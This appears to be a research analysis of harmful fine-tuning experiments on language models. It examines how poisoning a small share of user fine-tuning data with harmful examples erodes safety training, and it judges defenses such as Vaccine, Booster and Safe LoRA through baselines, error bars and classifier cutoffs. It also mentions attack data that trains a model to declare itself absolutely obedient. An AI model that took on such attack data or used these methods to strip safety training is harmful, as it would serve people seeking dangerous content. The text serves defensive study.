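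None of the four alignment sets in the table contains general instruction data (ordinary requests with helpful answers). The alignment stage therefore has to teach a base model both to answer questions and to answer some of them carefully.

In *Vaccine*, Huang and colleagues skipped alignment and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on clean SST2 data. When they asked the model how to make counterfeit money, it answered "counterfeit", because it had learned from SST2 to reply with a single word. The classifier counted the reply as harmless. When they replaced 2% of the data with harmful examples, the model wrote full sentences about photocopying banknotes. They concluded that alignment on safe answers teaches a base model to give complete answers, including harmful ones, but also gives it some resistance to producing harmful answers.

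Training on refusals teaches a model little about answering requests. In the default *Booster* run, the model trains on 5,000 refusals, then on 900 one-word movie ratings and 100 harmful answers. Those 100 are almost the only examples in which it carries out a request in full sentences, so the attack may be teaching it to follow instructions as well as removing its safety training. A released chat model already follows instructions, so the same 100 examples would affect it differently. Mixing ordinary conversations into the alignment data, as Hsiung and colleagues did with UltraChat, would remove most of this ambiguity.

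### One adapter or two

After alignment, the safety training sits in a LoRA adapter. In the double-adapter arrangement, the researcher adds this adapter permanently into the model's weights and trains a new one on the user's data. If $W_0$ is an original weight matrix, the two stages give

$$W_1 = W_0 + sBA, \qquad W_2 = W_1 + sB'A'.$$

The product $BA$ comes from alignment and $B'A'$ from user fine-tuning. The factor $s$ is a fixed scale, usually a setting called alpha divided by the rank, so alpha 4 and rank 32 give one eighth. Standard LoRA starts $B'$ at zero, so user fine-tuning begins from exactly the aligned model. In the single-adapter arrangement, the researcher keeps training $B$ and $A$ on the user's data, which directly overwrites the weights that hold the safety training.

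Even after the first adapter is merged, a second adapter could in principle undo the safety training. It has the same rank, so it could learn $B'A' = -BA$ and restore the base model exactly. Merging does change the path that training takes.

Huang and colleagues compared the two arrangements on three user tasks, including the news classification task AGNEWS. The table gives the harmful scores.

| User's task | SFT, one adapter | SFT, two adapters | Vaccine, one adapter | Vaccine, two adapters |
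|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 58.2% | 55.7% | 55.2% | 48.9% |
| AGNEWS | 59.0% | 53.4% | 53.4% | 47.8% |
| GSM8K | 70.6% | 77.6% | 68.4% | 69.4% |

Using two adapters lowered the harmful score on both classification tasks and raised it on GSM8K. In the undefended GSM8K run, the second adapter also raised accuracy from 18.6% to 23.2%, so it may have learned more of everything in the user's data. With Vaccine, however, accuracy on GSM8K fell slightly. With only 500 test prompts, a score near 55% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the smaller differences may be noise. The larger ones are about the size of the improvements that defense papers report, so a paper should state which adapter arrangement it used.

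Some papers don't make clear whether alignment and fine-tuning use the same adapter. The main text of *Vaccine* says that SFT and Vaccine both use two adapters, but its appendix says that all methods use the same adapter for both stages. Nguyen and colleagues mention merging the alignment adapter only when describing Vaccine. If their other methods kept a single adapter, that could account for part of any difference from Vaccine. Entesari and Fazlyab merge the adapter for every method, so that user fine-tuning starts from "a well-defined aligned checkpoint".

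### How alignment compares with the attack

The *Booster* settings show how unequal the two stages are. Alignment takes $5{,}000/10 \times 20 = 10{,}000$ steps, and user fine-tuning takes $1{,}000/10 \times 20 = 2{,}000$. The learning rate is also 50 times smaller in user fine-tuning. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps gives

$$0.0005 \times 10{,}000 = 5 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.00001 \times 2{,}000 = 0.02,$$

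so alignment has 250 times the training budget of the attack by this measure. At $p = 0.1$, the model also sees 100,000 safe answers during alignment, counting repeats, and only 2,000 harmful ones during the attack.

The ratio varies a lot between experiments. For SST2 it is 500 in *Vaccine*, about 250 for Nguyen and colleagues, and 37.5 for the undefended baseline of Entesari and Fazlyab. It also depends on the user's task. *Vaccine* trains on GSM8K for 50 epochs instead of 20 because the model needs longer to learn it. With 5,000 examples, that makes 50,000 steps and lowers the ratio to 40. The data also contains 500 harmful examples instead of 100. Both differences may help explain why harmful scores are so much higher for GSM8K than for SST2.

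The ratio is only a rough guide to how far the weights move, because of how the optimizer works. All four papers use AdamW, which updates a weight $w$ by

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\left(\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon} + \lambda w_t\right).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat m_t$ is a running average of recent gradients, $\hat v_t$ is a running average of their squares, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. When a weight's gradients keep the same sign, the fraction is close to 1 or −1 and the weight moves by about $\eta$ per step. When their signs keep changing, the fraction is close to zero. The learning rate times the number of steps is therefore roughly the farthest a weight could move if every step went in the same direction.

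Alignment probably falls well short of this limit, so the true ratio of distances is probably well below 250. Once the model nearly fits its examples, the remaining gradients are small and inconsistent, and many later steps cancel out. The attack is short and uses new data, so its steps may cancel less. Weight decay, the last term in the formula, also pulls the adapter's weights toward zero. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a constant learning rate, it alone would shrink them by about 39% over the 10,000 alignment steps and by 0.2% over the attack.

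LoRA complicates the comparison further because it changes the model's weights by the product of two matrices, not by either one alone. The distance between weights is also a poor measure of behavior, because a small change in the right direction can undo a refusal that a larger change in another direction may leave intact.

Still, a gap this large is a reason to ask whether the attack is too gentle. Huang and colleagues write in their survey that they prefer the small user learning rate partly because it teaches the user's task without raising the harmful score much. That is a sensible choice for a provider, but it means the standard experiment already includes one precaution by the provider. Attacks with a larger training budget can do more damage.

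The in-house stage can therefore lead researchers to underestimate or overestimate how durable a developer's safety training is. Its content is narrow, so the model may lose its safety behavior sooner than a chat model would. But the model also sees each answer many times, and in the two original recipes it could probably recite most of them by the end of the stage. The attack that follows is comparatively mild. Together, these could make the model's safety training look more durable than a developer's. The settings alone don't show which error is larger.

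## Measuring the aligned model before the attack

Papers on harmful fine-tuning usually report the harmful score after the attack first. That score reflects both the damage from the harmful examples and the faults the model already had, and a base model aligned on a few thousand BeaverTails answers can have many. To separate the two, a researcher needs the harmful score before the attack and the harmful score after fine-tuning on the user's task without harmful examples.

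### The model that looked safer without alignment

The main results of *Vaccine* show why one earlier score isn't enough. After clean fine-tuning on SST2, the SFT-aligned Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 48.6% of the 500 test prompts. An unaligned Llama-2-7B scored 34.2%, so alignment seems to have made the model more harmful.

Huang and colleagues attribute this to SST2 teaching an unaligned model to give one-word replies, which the classifier marks as harmless. The aligned model had already learned to write full sentences. Before fine-tuning, the base model scored 72.6%. Fine-tuning on clean SST2 data cut this to about 34%, and making 2% of the data harmful raised it to 73.4%.

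The alignment loss moved in the opposite direction from the harmful score. The unaligned model's loss on the safe answers was highest after clean fine-tuning, when its harmful score was lowest, because its single-word answers were a poor match for the full safe answers. A researcher using only one of these measures would misjudge the model.

The choice of reference point also changes how large the attack's effect appears. At a poison ratio of 0.1, the unaligned model scored 77.6%, which is 43.4 points above its clean score but only 5.0 points above its score before fine-tuning. Most of the 43.4-point difference is probably due to the model answering in sentences again.

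Huang and colleagues used the reversal to dispute Qi and colleagues' claim that harmless fine-tuning data consistently degrades safety. They concluded that the effect depends on the model and the dataset. Their example is weak support, since the score fell only because the model had stopped giving proper answers. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) provides better support. It trained Llama-3.1-8B on harmless data and found that the model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests after training on GSM8K and between 34.4% and 59.0% after training on Alpaca's general instructions. The clean run therefore has to use the same user task as the attack.

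### Splitting the gain

Let $S_m$ be the starting harmful score of model $m$, and $H_m(p)$ its score after user fine-tuning at poison ratio $p$. Then

$$H_m(p) = S_m + \big[H_m(0) - S_m\big] + \big[H_m(p) - H_m(0)\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of the user's task. The second is the harm caused by the attack, which we write as $A_m(p)$. It also includes a small effect from having fewer harmless examples, because most experiments fix the total number of user examples and each harmful example replaces a harmless one.

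For an undefended baseline $B$ and a defense $D$, the gain that a paper reports is

$$H_B(p) - H_D(p) = \big[H_B(0) - H_D(0)\big] + \big[A_B(p) - A_D(p)\big].$$

The first bracket is a gap that exists without any harmful data, and only the second measures resistance to the attack. The table applies this to the SST2 results in *Vaccine*, with scores in percent and differences in percentage points.

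| Poison ratio | SFT | Vaccine | Reported gain | Gap in the clean run | Gain against the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49.8 | 42.2 | 7.6 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.05 | 52.6 | 42.8 | 9.8 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| 0.1 | 55.2 | 48.2 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 60.0 | 56.6 | 3.4 | 6.2 | −2.8 |

At the default ratio of 0.1, the SFT model's harmful score rose from 48.6% to 55.2% and the Vaccine model's from 42.4% to 48.2%. The rises are almost equal, and 6.2 points of the final 7.0-point gap existed before anyone added harmful examples. The reduction of up to 9.8 points highlighted in the paper's introduction comes from the run at 0.05, where the clean gap again accounts for 6.2 points. At 0.2, the Vaccine model's score rose more than the SFT model's, by 14.2 points compared with 11.4, but still finished lower because it had started lower.

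A safer starting model is a real benefit, since a customer only cares how harmful the final model is. But by that standard, Vaccine has to be compared with every other way of making a model safer before the attack, and the switch to refusal data in *Booster* seems to have helped far more.

These differences also need error bars. If a model's true harmful rate is $h$ and the test has $n$ prompts, the standard error of its score is

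$$\sqrt{\frac{h(1-h)}{n}},$$

which is about 2.2 points for a rate near 50% and 500 prompts. For the difference between two independent scores it is about 3.2 points. The last column of the table combines four scores, which brings it to about 4.5. By this standard, none of the values in that column differs clearly from zero. That includes the −2.8, so the results don't establish that Vaccine makes a model more vulnerable at high poison ratios either.

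This calculation is too pessimistic if all the models answered the same 500 prompts, as they probably did. Some prompts draw a harmful answer from almost any model, and they cancel out in a comparison. If the classifier's verdicts on two models differ on a share $d$ of the prompts, and the scores differ by $\Delta$, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d-\Delta^2}{n}}.$$

With disagreement on 20% of the prompts and a gap of 6.2 points, this is 2.0 points instead of 3.2. Calculating it requires the verdict on every prompt, but published tables give only totals. A team that saves those verdicts can make a much more precise comparison without any extra evaluation.

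Neither formula accounts for variation between training runs. An appendix to *Vaccine* that tests a faster version of the method lists 59.2% for SFT and 50.4% for Vaccine, apparently with the default settings. The main table lists 55.2% and 48.2%. If the settings were the same, the SFT baseline moved by 4 points between runs, which is more than any value in the last column above.

Most other results in the paper can't be split, because they have no clean run. The comparison across models reports gains of 5.6 points for OPT-2.7B and 6.4 for Vicuna-7B, both close to the clean gap on Llama-2-7B. The poison ratio in that comparison is also unclear, because the caption gives the default of 0.1 but the Llama-2-7B scores match the run at 0.05.

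### Where the aligned models started

The gap in clean scores could have arisen during alignment or during the SST2 training. Huang and colleagues report a starting harmful score of 43.8% for the Vaccine model in a table about combining defenses. Its clean score was 42.4%, so the SST2 training changed its harmful score very little.

The paper gives no starting score for the SFT model, but we can estimate one from a comparison method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which starts from the SFT-aligned model and penalizes changes to its weights during user fine-tuning. EWC scored 50.6% at every poison ratio, which suggests the attack barely changed the model's score. The same penalty on the Vaccine model gave 44.6%, within a point of that model's known starting score. The SFT model therefore probably started near 50%, and most of Vaccine's advantage was probably there before any user fine-tuning.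 If so, the experiment mostly measures how well the alignment stage worked.

### The same split on refusal-trained models

In *Booster*, the aligned models' harmful scores in the clean run are 1.3% for SFT, 1.3% for Vaccine and 1.9% for Booster. The starting scores were probably similar, since Huang and colleagues found that training on SST2 alone hardly changed the harmful score. The table gives the attack-caused harm, $A_m(p)$, in percentage points.

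| Poison ratio | SFT | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20.6 | 10.8 | 2.9 |
| 0.1 | 32.4 | 27.0 | 6.4 |
| 0.15 | 48.0 | 42.8 | 12.3 |
| 0.2 | 60.4 | 53.9 | 23.6 |

Booster's gain over SFT at a ratio of 0.1 is 25.4 points, with −0.6 from the clean gap and 26.0 from resistance to the attack. The test used 1,000 prompts, so the standard error is about 0.4 points for a score of 1.3% and 1.5 points for a score of 33.7%. These errors are too small for random variation in the prompts to explain the gain.

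Vaccine also looks better here. At a ratio of 0.05, its gain over SFT is 9.8 points, the same as in its own paper, but none of that gain was present in the clean run, compared with 6.2 points in the paper.

The low starting score also makes the attack look far more powerful. At a ratio of 0.1, ordinary SFT alignment lost 32.4 points in the refusal setup and 6.6 in the older one. Part of the difference is arithmetic, since a model that starts at 48.6% has only 51.4 points left to lose. As a share of the points available, the losses are 33% and 13%, so the refusal-trained model still lost more. At a ratio of 0.2, the two SFT baselines finished at 61.7% and 60.0%. Before the attack, one of these models refused nearly everything and the other failed about half the time, a difference that the final scores alone don't show.

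Nguyen and colleagues also trained on refusals, used GSM8K as the user's task, and averaged over three seeds. At a ratio of 0.2, the SFT model rose from 2.1% to 23.9% and the Vaccine model from 1.3% to 23.6%. The attack-caused harm was 21.9 points for SFT and 22.3 for Vaccine, so Vaccine gave no protection in this test. Booster rose by only 7.7 points. When every model starts close to zero, a table can show clearly whether a defense worked.

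### How a released model starts

A released chat model is the natural standard for judging an aligned model's harmful score before the attack. Yang and colleagues measured a harmful score of 2.4% for a chat model after clean fine-tuning with the defense Lisa. The SFT baseline in *Vaccine* had a clean harmful score about 20 times as high.

*SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-2-7B-chat and in-house aligned models on another benchmark before attacking them. Its harmfulness rate counts only answers with the highest harm rating, so it isn't comparable with the BeaverTails scores. By this measure, Llama-2-7B started at 26.7%, a version aligned with Targeted Vaccine at 16.6%, a version aligned with Booster at 0% and Llama-2-7B-chat at 0.3%.

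Most of the rates for the base and in-house models are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests a test of 30 prompts. In that case, 26.7% is eight answers, 16.6% is five, and a score of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. The chat model's 0.3% must come from a larger set, since one answer out of 30 would be 3.3%.

A low starting score makes the attack's effect measurable, but it doesn't predict how long the safety training will last. The Booster model and the chat model both passed this check. After fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples, the Booster model's rate was 66.7% and the chat model's was 50.0%. After 100 examples, the Booster model's rate was 53.3% and the chat model's was 80.0%.

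Scoring details can also change the starting score. Entesari and Fazlyab describe the BeaverTails classifier as giving a probability for each category of harm, and they flag an answer if the highest probability exceeds 0.4. They also report percentiles of this highest probability across their 700 test prompts. Two models can have the same starting score while one has many more answers just under the cutoff, where a small change would get them flagged.

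The simplest way to get a fair comparison is to test Llama-2-7B-chat with the same prompts, cutoff and answer length. If the chat model scores 2% and the in-house model scores 45%, the alignment stage needs more work before an attack experiment can be very informative. If the starting model is an instruct model, it also needs testing before in-house alignment, because that stage can worsen its score.

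### Other checks before the attack

A low harmful score can also come from a model that has memorized the test questions, refuses everything or no longer writes sensible text. The following checks help rule out these causes.

| Check | How a failure shows |
|---|---|
| Harmful prompts from another dataset | The harmful score is low on BeaverTails and much higher elsewhere |
| Harmless requests, some with alarming words | The model refuses them, or is unusually bad at the user's task after clean fine-tuning |
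| General ability | The model scores near or below chance on simple tasks |
| Reading a sample of answers | The classifier has passed replies that are irrelevant, garbled or one word long |
| Several seeds, with alignment repeated each time | Runs of one method differ as much as the methods do |

Testing on prompts from another dataset matters because BeaverTails usually supplies the alignment data, the attack data and the test prompts. Liu and colleagues' SFT-aligned Llama-2-7B had a clean score of 1.0% on BeaverTails questions. Chen and colleagues aligned a model with Targeted Vaccine, the defense from Liu and colleagues' paper, and it started at 16.6% on the other benchmark. This is only a hint, because the training and scoring differed and the sample was tiny, but a low score on BeaverTails with a higher one on other prompts is the pattern to look for.

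Over-refusal is easiest to miss when the user supplies plenty of data, because the user's examples can train it away. In *Booster*, with 500 user examples of which 10% were harmful, the SFT model classified 85.4% of the reviews correctly and the Booster model 92.7%. With 1,000 examples, both scored about 93%. Testing the aligned model before it is trained on any user data would detect over-refusal directly, and requests like Zhang and colleagues' "kill time" prompts suit this test well.

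General ability is worth measuring because some alignment sets contain no ordinary instructions. Before user fine-tuning, the model aligned with Vaccine scored 17.6% on SST2, where guessing between the two labels would score 50%. It scored 28.8% on AGNEWS, which has four categories. These scores were probably low because the model wrote sentences when the instruction asked for a single label.

Standard exams can also reveal a model that is harmless only because it is broken. Chen and colleagues built a defense that trains a model to answer harmful questions with good but unrelated text, such as a biography of J.K. Rowling, so that an attack ruins its general ability. After the attack, their version of Llama-2-7B-chat had a harmfulness rate of 0%, but its score on MMLU had fallen from 47.0% to 29.3%. MMLU is a broad exam with four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. Chen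 and colleagues intended this collapse, but in another experiment the same 0% could be mistaken for successful alignment.

Reading the answers catches misleading classifier verdicts, whether harmless or harmful. In *Vaccine*, the fine-tuned Vaccine model was asked how to play Russian roulette and suggested downloading the game from the Russian developer's website. The classifier passed the answer as harmless. In *Booster*, the Vaccine model was asked about hiding a body from a search dog and gave the depth for burying a Labrador retriever. The classifier flagged the answer for violence. Both models had misunderstood the question, so neither verdict is much evidence about their safety training.

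Keyword scoring is worse because it can give a refusal a higher harm score than dangerous instructions. Akram and colleagues counted words such as "illegal" and "harm" in the answers of three defended models. Before the attack, all three models refused all ten test prompts, yet their harm scores were between 24 and 27 out of 100. After the attack, refusals fell to between 20% and 50%, but the harm scores fell or stayed the same. Akram and colleagues point out that the refusals had contained many of the listed words, and show that a polite refusal can score 30 while dangerous instructions with none of the words score 0. Ten prompts are also too few to establish that a model was safe before the attack, because ten refusals out of ten are compatible with a true refusal rate as low as about 72%.

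Variation between seeds can be larger than any of these effects. The three Alpaca runs in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* differed only in their seed, and the resulting models complied with 59.0%, 34.4% and 47.2% of harmful requests. A second judge model gave figures within 3 points of these, so the spread came from the training, not the scoring. With this much variation, comparing two methods using one run of each could put the worse method ahead by 20 points.

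Repeating only the user fine-tuning would miss some of this variation, because the alignment stage is also random. Akram and colleagues ran one configuration twice from the beginning and got keyword harm scores of 24 and 32 before the attack. After the attack, one model refused two of the ten prompts and the other refused four.

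## Aligning a model that was already aligned

Researchers designed the in-house alignment stage for base models, which have no safety training to lose. Some now run it on released instruct models too. In the most detailed experiment of this kind, the stage made two of three models more harmful before any attack began.

### What the extra stage did

Entesari and Fazlyab trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen-3.5-9B and Qwen-3.5-4B on 5,000 BeaverTails pairs labeled safe, for 3 epochs at a learning rate of 0.0005. They then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 user examples. Half of these were harmful, which makes the attack much stronger than the usual one with 10% harmful examples. They computed harmful scores from answers of up to 512 tokens to 700 held-out BeaverTails prompts.

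In their results, the "Base" row is the instruct model as its developer released it, and the "Aligned (SFT)" row is the same model after the in-house stage. The table below gives the harmful scores in percent, with SST2 as the user's task, and the changes in percentage points.

| Model | As released | After in-house alignment | After the attack, undefended | Change from alignment | Change from attack |
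|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.3 | 78.6 | 91.0 | +23.3 | +12.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 43.4 | 54.6 | 67.0 | +11.2 | +12.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 43.0 | 35.0 | 54.6 | −8.0 | +19.6 |

On Llama, the safety training raised the harmful score almost twice as much as the 500 harmful examples did. On Qwen-3.5-9B the two effects were about equal, and only Qwen-3.5-4B became safer.

With 700 prompts, the standard error of each change from alignment is at most 2.7 points, so the choice of prompts can't explain these results. Variation between training runs might explain some of them. Entesari and Fazlyab repeated the user fine-tuning with three seeds but give only one figure for each aligned model. The two Qwen models started within half a point of each other and ended almost 20 points apart. It's unclear how much of that gap is due to their size and how much to chance.

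Accuracy on the user's tasks, measured before any user fine-tuning, fell in eight of nine cases. Llama dropped from 99.5% to 83.0% on SST2, and Qwen-3.5-9B from 38.0% to 25.0% on GSM8K. Part of the drop on the classification tasks may come from the scoring. An answer to SST2 or AGNEWS counts as correct if it contains the right label anywhere, even if it also contains wrong ones. This could be how the released Qwen-3.5-4B scored 100% on AGNEWS. A model that learned to give shorter answers, with fewer labels in each, would score lower without getting worse at the task.

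### A worse model as the standard of success

Entesari and Fazlyab judge defenses by how close they keep the model to its aligned state, writing that "the reference that matters is the aligned model". On Llama with SST2, Safe LoRA scored 79.4% and their own method 77.6%, compared with 78.6% for the aligned model. By their standard, both defenses prevented nearly all the damage. But the model the provider started with scored 55.3%, so the final model is more than 22 points worse than that under either defense.

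None of the eight defenses in the main comparison brought Llama or Qwen-3.5-9B back to its released level on any of the three tasks. On Qwen-3.5-4B, three of the defenses finished below the released level on every task, partly because the aligned model was already safer.

Their own method is tied to the aligned model by design. It measures how much less likely each safe answer has become since the in-house stage, $\Delta\ell_i(\theta)$, and aims to satisfy

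$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{\Delta\ell_i(\theta)>\tau\}\le\alpha.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. With $\tau = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, at most 5% of the safe answers may lose more than about a tenth of their probability. Training uses a stricter condition that has usable gradients. The method therefore preserves what the model learned from the 5,000 BeaverTails answers, including any harmful behavior that came with it. Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge that the constraint limits degradation from the reference model, not absolute harm.

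Safe LoRA stays near the aligned model only because it undoes most of the fine-tuning the customer paid for. On GSM8K, the Llama model it produced scored 17.3%, almost the same as the aligned model's 17.5%, while the undefended model reached 35.5%. The resulting model is much like the aligned one and has the same faults.

The experiment lacks a run that attacks the released model directly, so we can't tell whether the in-house stage gives any protection. The closest substitute is *SLDR* (Zhang et al.), which attacked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as released, with the same LoRA settings, user learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. At a poison ratio of 0.5 on SST2, its undefended model had a harmful score of 34.3%, compared with 91.0% here. *SLDR* used a different classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, which may account for much of the gap, but the gap is large enough to make the missing run worth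 doing.

### Vaccine and Booster

On Qwen-3.5-4B, Vaccine and Booster did worse than no defense on all three tasks. With SST2, they finished at 68.8% and 66.5%, compared with 54.6% for the undefended baseline. Entesari and Fazlyab conclude that smoothing or perturbing the objective moves harm around without controlling it. But these two models were aligned for 20 epochs rather than 3, which could also explain the results.

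Their runs at other poison ratios suggest where the two gaps arose. Vaccine was 15.0 points worse than the baseline at a ratio of 0.05 and 14.2 points worse at 0.5. A gap that stays about the same while the harmful data grows tenfold probably existed before the attack, so the alignment stage seems to have caused it. Booster's gap grew from 3.9 to 11.9 points over the same range, so its model seems to have been more vulnerable to the attack. The two models' harmful scores before the attack would settle this, but the paper doesn't include them.

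Akram and colleagues avoided the problem by aligning the model for the same number of epochs with every method. Chen and colleagues tested Booster and Targeted Vaccine only on the base version of Llama-2-7B because both defenses target pretrained models.

### Other retrained chat models

Chen and colleagues also retrained Llama-2-7B-chat with four methods and rated the harmfulness of its answers from 1 to 5. The released model averaged 1.06. The average rose to 1.26 after TAR, 1.57 after DeepAlign (which is meant to extend safety training beyond the first few tokens of an answer) and 2.14 after their own method. Only SimPO, a form of preference training, lowered it, to 1.01.

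Three of the four methods therefore made the average slightly worse, but this is weak evidence of the effect in Llama-3.1. The share of answers with the highest harm rating never exceeded 3.3%. Chen and colleagues' own method produces unrelated replies, which the judge may rate as worse than refusals. None of the four methods is ordinary SFT on BeaverTails safe answers, so these results don't replicate the experiment.

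The best counterexample is in Entesari and Fazlyab's appendix, where they aligned the same three models with Antibody. The starting harmful scores were 42.6% for Llama, 22.4% for Qwen-3.5-9B and 20.4% for Qwen-3.5-4B, all well below the scores of the released models. Retraining an instruct model can therefore make it safer on this test, but here it also lowered accuracy on SST2 before user fine-tuning, to between 77.5% and 83.5%.

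Entesari and Fazlyab point out that Antibody changes both the objective and the number of epochs, so the improvement can't be attributed to either one alone. The new objective also includes stock refusals to harmful questions, so the content of the answers is another possible explanation.

### Why the harmful score rose

The classifier's cutoff of 0.4 is the only possible explanation for the increase in answers flagged as harmful that the published data can test. On Llama, the median harm probability rose from 0.435 to 0.781 during alignment, so any cutoff between those values would flag fewer than half of the released model's answers and more than half of the aligned model's. The cutoff therefore didn't cause the increase, but it does affect the released model's score, since about 37 of its 700 answers fell between 0.4 and 0.435.

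For Qwen-3.5-4B, the cutoff determines whether alignment appears to have helped. The median score fell from 0.365 to 0.296, but the 90th percentile rose from 0.707 to 0.738. The model looked safer at a cutoff of 0.4 but would have looked more harmful at 0.72. Alignment seems to have made most answers less harmful while making the most harmful ones worse.

The content of the answers is probably the most important cause. A released model refuses many BeaverTails questions, and the in-house stage trains it to give Alpaca-7B's answers instead. Wang, Hu and colleagues (*Safety Offset Learning*, 2026) found that training released models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to answer harmless prompts they used to refuse can also make them comply with harmful requests.

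Other experiments also suggest that the type of answer matters more than whether the starting model was already aligned. The base model that Nguyen and colleagues aligned on refusals, at the same learning rate, was rarely harmful after clean fine-tuning, while the one in *Vaccine*, aligned on safe answers, failed about half the time. Entesari and Fazlyab's models already had a developer's safety training but still did far worse than the refusal-trained model. However, the experiments also differed in their models and number of epochs.

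A safe answer may not have to be a refusal, though. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned pretrained models on different kinds of safe answers to harmful prompts. With BeaverTails prompts, 41.9% of the model's answers were harmful after training on a fixed refusal and 35.1% after training on answers that explained what was wrong with each request. After further fine-tuning on harmless data, the rates rose to 79.8% and 60.6%. An instruct model wrote those explanations to address the harm, whereas the BeaverTails answers, which came from Alpaca-7B, only had to avoid it. Their quality may be more of a problem than the fact that they aren't refusals.

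Ordinary fine-tuning could also have eroded the developer's safety training, whatever the answers contained. The evidence is mixed. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed at a harmfulness of 0.12 after fine-tuning on harmless data, while a model with safety training added by the researchers went from 0.09 to 0.83. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored only 1.6% in *SLDR* after clean fine-tuning on SST2. But neither test used the in-house stage's dataset, and Llama-3.1-8B lost much more of its safety when researchers trained it on Alpaca's general instructions. BeaverTails answers come from a model trained on Alpaca data, so training on them may have a similar effect.

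The high learning rate may also have contributed to the damage, because researchers chose it for base models that hadn't been aligned. However, a high rate alone isn't enough to cause the damage. Antibody's alignment used the same rate for 20 epochs and lowered the harmful score. In *SLDR*, Zhang and colleagues repaired attacked models by training on 100 harmful prompts with safe responses, also at 0.0005 for 20 epochs. Training only two layers lowered the harmful score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 0.2%, and training the other layers instead lowered it to 0.9%. That repair took 200 steps, compared with 1,500 for the in-house stage. A high rate may still make bad training data more damaging.

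Prompt format is another possibility. Instruct models expect special markers around the user's message and can behave quite differently without them. Entesari and Fazlyab don't specify their prompt format. The released Llama's harmful score of 55.3% is surprisingly high for a model with extensive safety training. Its 18.5% on GSM8K is surprisingly low, since the same model reached 72.1% in *SLDR* after fine-tuning on that task. A missing chat format could contribute to both, though the 256-token answer limit could also lower the math score. If the format was wrong, the "Base" row understates how safe the released model is in normal use, and the true damage from alignment could be larger than 23 points.

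### Runs that would separate the causes

Each run below changes one part of the original experiment.

| Run | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Attack the released model with no in-house stage | Whether the stage protects the model at all |
| Align on refusals to the same 5,000 questions | The content of the answers |
| Align on the released model's own harmless answers to those questions | Whether training does damage even when it teaches almost nothing new |
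| Replace the safety data with 5,000 ordinary instructions and answers | Erosion from general fine-tuning |
| Align at a lower learning rate until the alignment loss is the same | The learning rate, without confusing it with undertraining |
| Align the baseline for 20 epochs, or Vaccine and Booster for 3 | The defenses, separately from the length of training |
| Test the released and aligned models in the official chat format, with a second classifier | Errors in measurement |

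The alignment runs need several seeds each, but most of them are short. Entesari and Fazlyab report about 28 examples per second for ordinary SFT of Qwen-3.5-4B on SST2, using one A100 GPU. At that speed, 3 epochs on 5,000 examples would take about nine minutes, and somewhat longer with BeaverTails because its answers are longer than movie-review labels. A team with time for only one extra run should attack the released model directly. If that model ends up safer than the one with in-house alignment, the experiment is better without the extra stage.

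## How the amount and kind of safety training change the damage

The experiments compared so far differ in their safety data, training length and attacks, so we can't tell from them how much of the damage depends on the alignment stage. Three groups have run a better test with Llama-2-7B, varying the alignment stage and then fine-tuning every model in the same way. More safety training usually left the model safer after fine-tuning in two of these experiments, but less safe in the third.

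### More preference data

*LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) aligned the base model by DPO on between 22,500 and 65,600 examples from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons between answers, then fine-tuned each aligned model on GSM8K. GPT-4o mini rated the answers to 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a jailbreak benchmark, on a five-point scale, and an attack counted as successful if the answer got the worst rating.

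Before the GSM8K training, attack success was at most 1% for every model. Afterward, it was 33% for the model with the fewest alignment examples and 15% for the one with the most. It didn't fall steadily in between, with 32% at 32,800 examples and 36% at 45,000. The 33% is uncertain, because a later table in the paper gives 47% for the same model and an appendix gives 53%. Depending on which figure is right, attack success was 18 to 38 points lower with the largest set than with the smallest.

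GSM8K contains no harmful examples, so this result applies to clean fine-tuning, not to an attack. The models trained on more examples also trained for more steps. Each trained for three epochs in batches of 128, or about 530 steps for the smallest set and 1,540 for the largest. Repeating the smallest set for 1,540 steps would show whether new examples or extra training caused the difference.

The trend sometimes reverses on other tasks and on Mistral-7B. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeed after fine-tuning. Identity shifting trains the model on ten examples in which it declares itself absolutely obedient.

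| Later fine-tuning | Llama-2-7B, 22,500 | Llama-2-7B, 65,600 | Mistral-7B, 22,500 | Mistral-7B, 65,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 47 | 11 | 12 | 22 |
| Alpaca | 69 | 32 | 80 | 69 |
| Identity shifting | 69.3 | 84.3 | 48.3 | 36.6 |

The identity-shifting figures are averages of three runs. For the larger Mistral set, those runs gave 68%, 0% and 42%, so the average is unreliable. Perin and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama model aligned on 65,600 examples on Pure Bad, a set of 100 harmful question-answer pairs, and attack success reached 63%. They didn't repeat this with models aligned on the smaller sets, so the experiment doesn't show whether more preference data protects against fine-tuning on harmful examples.

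### What fine-tuning does to the alignment weights

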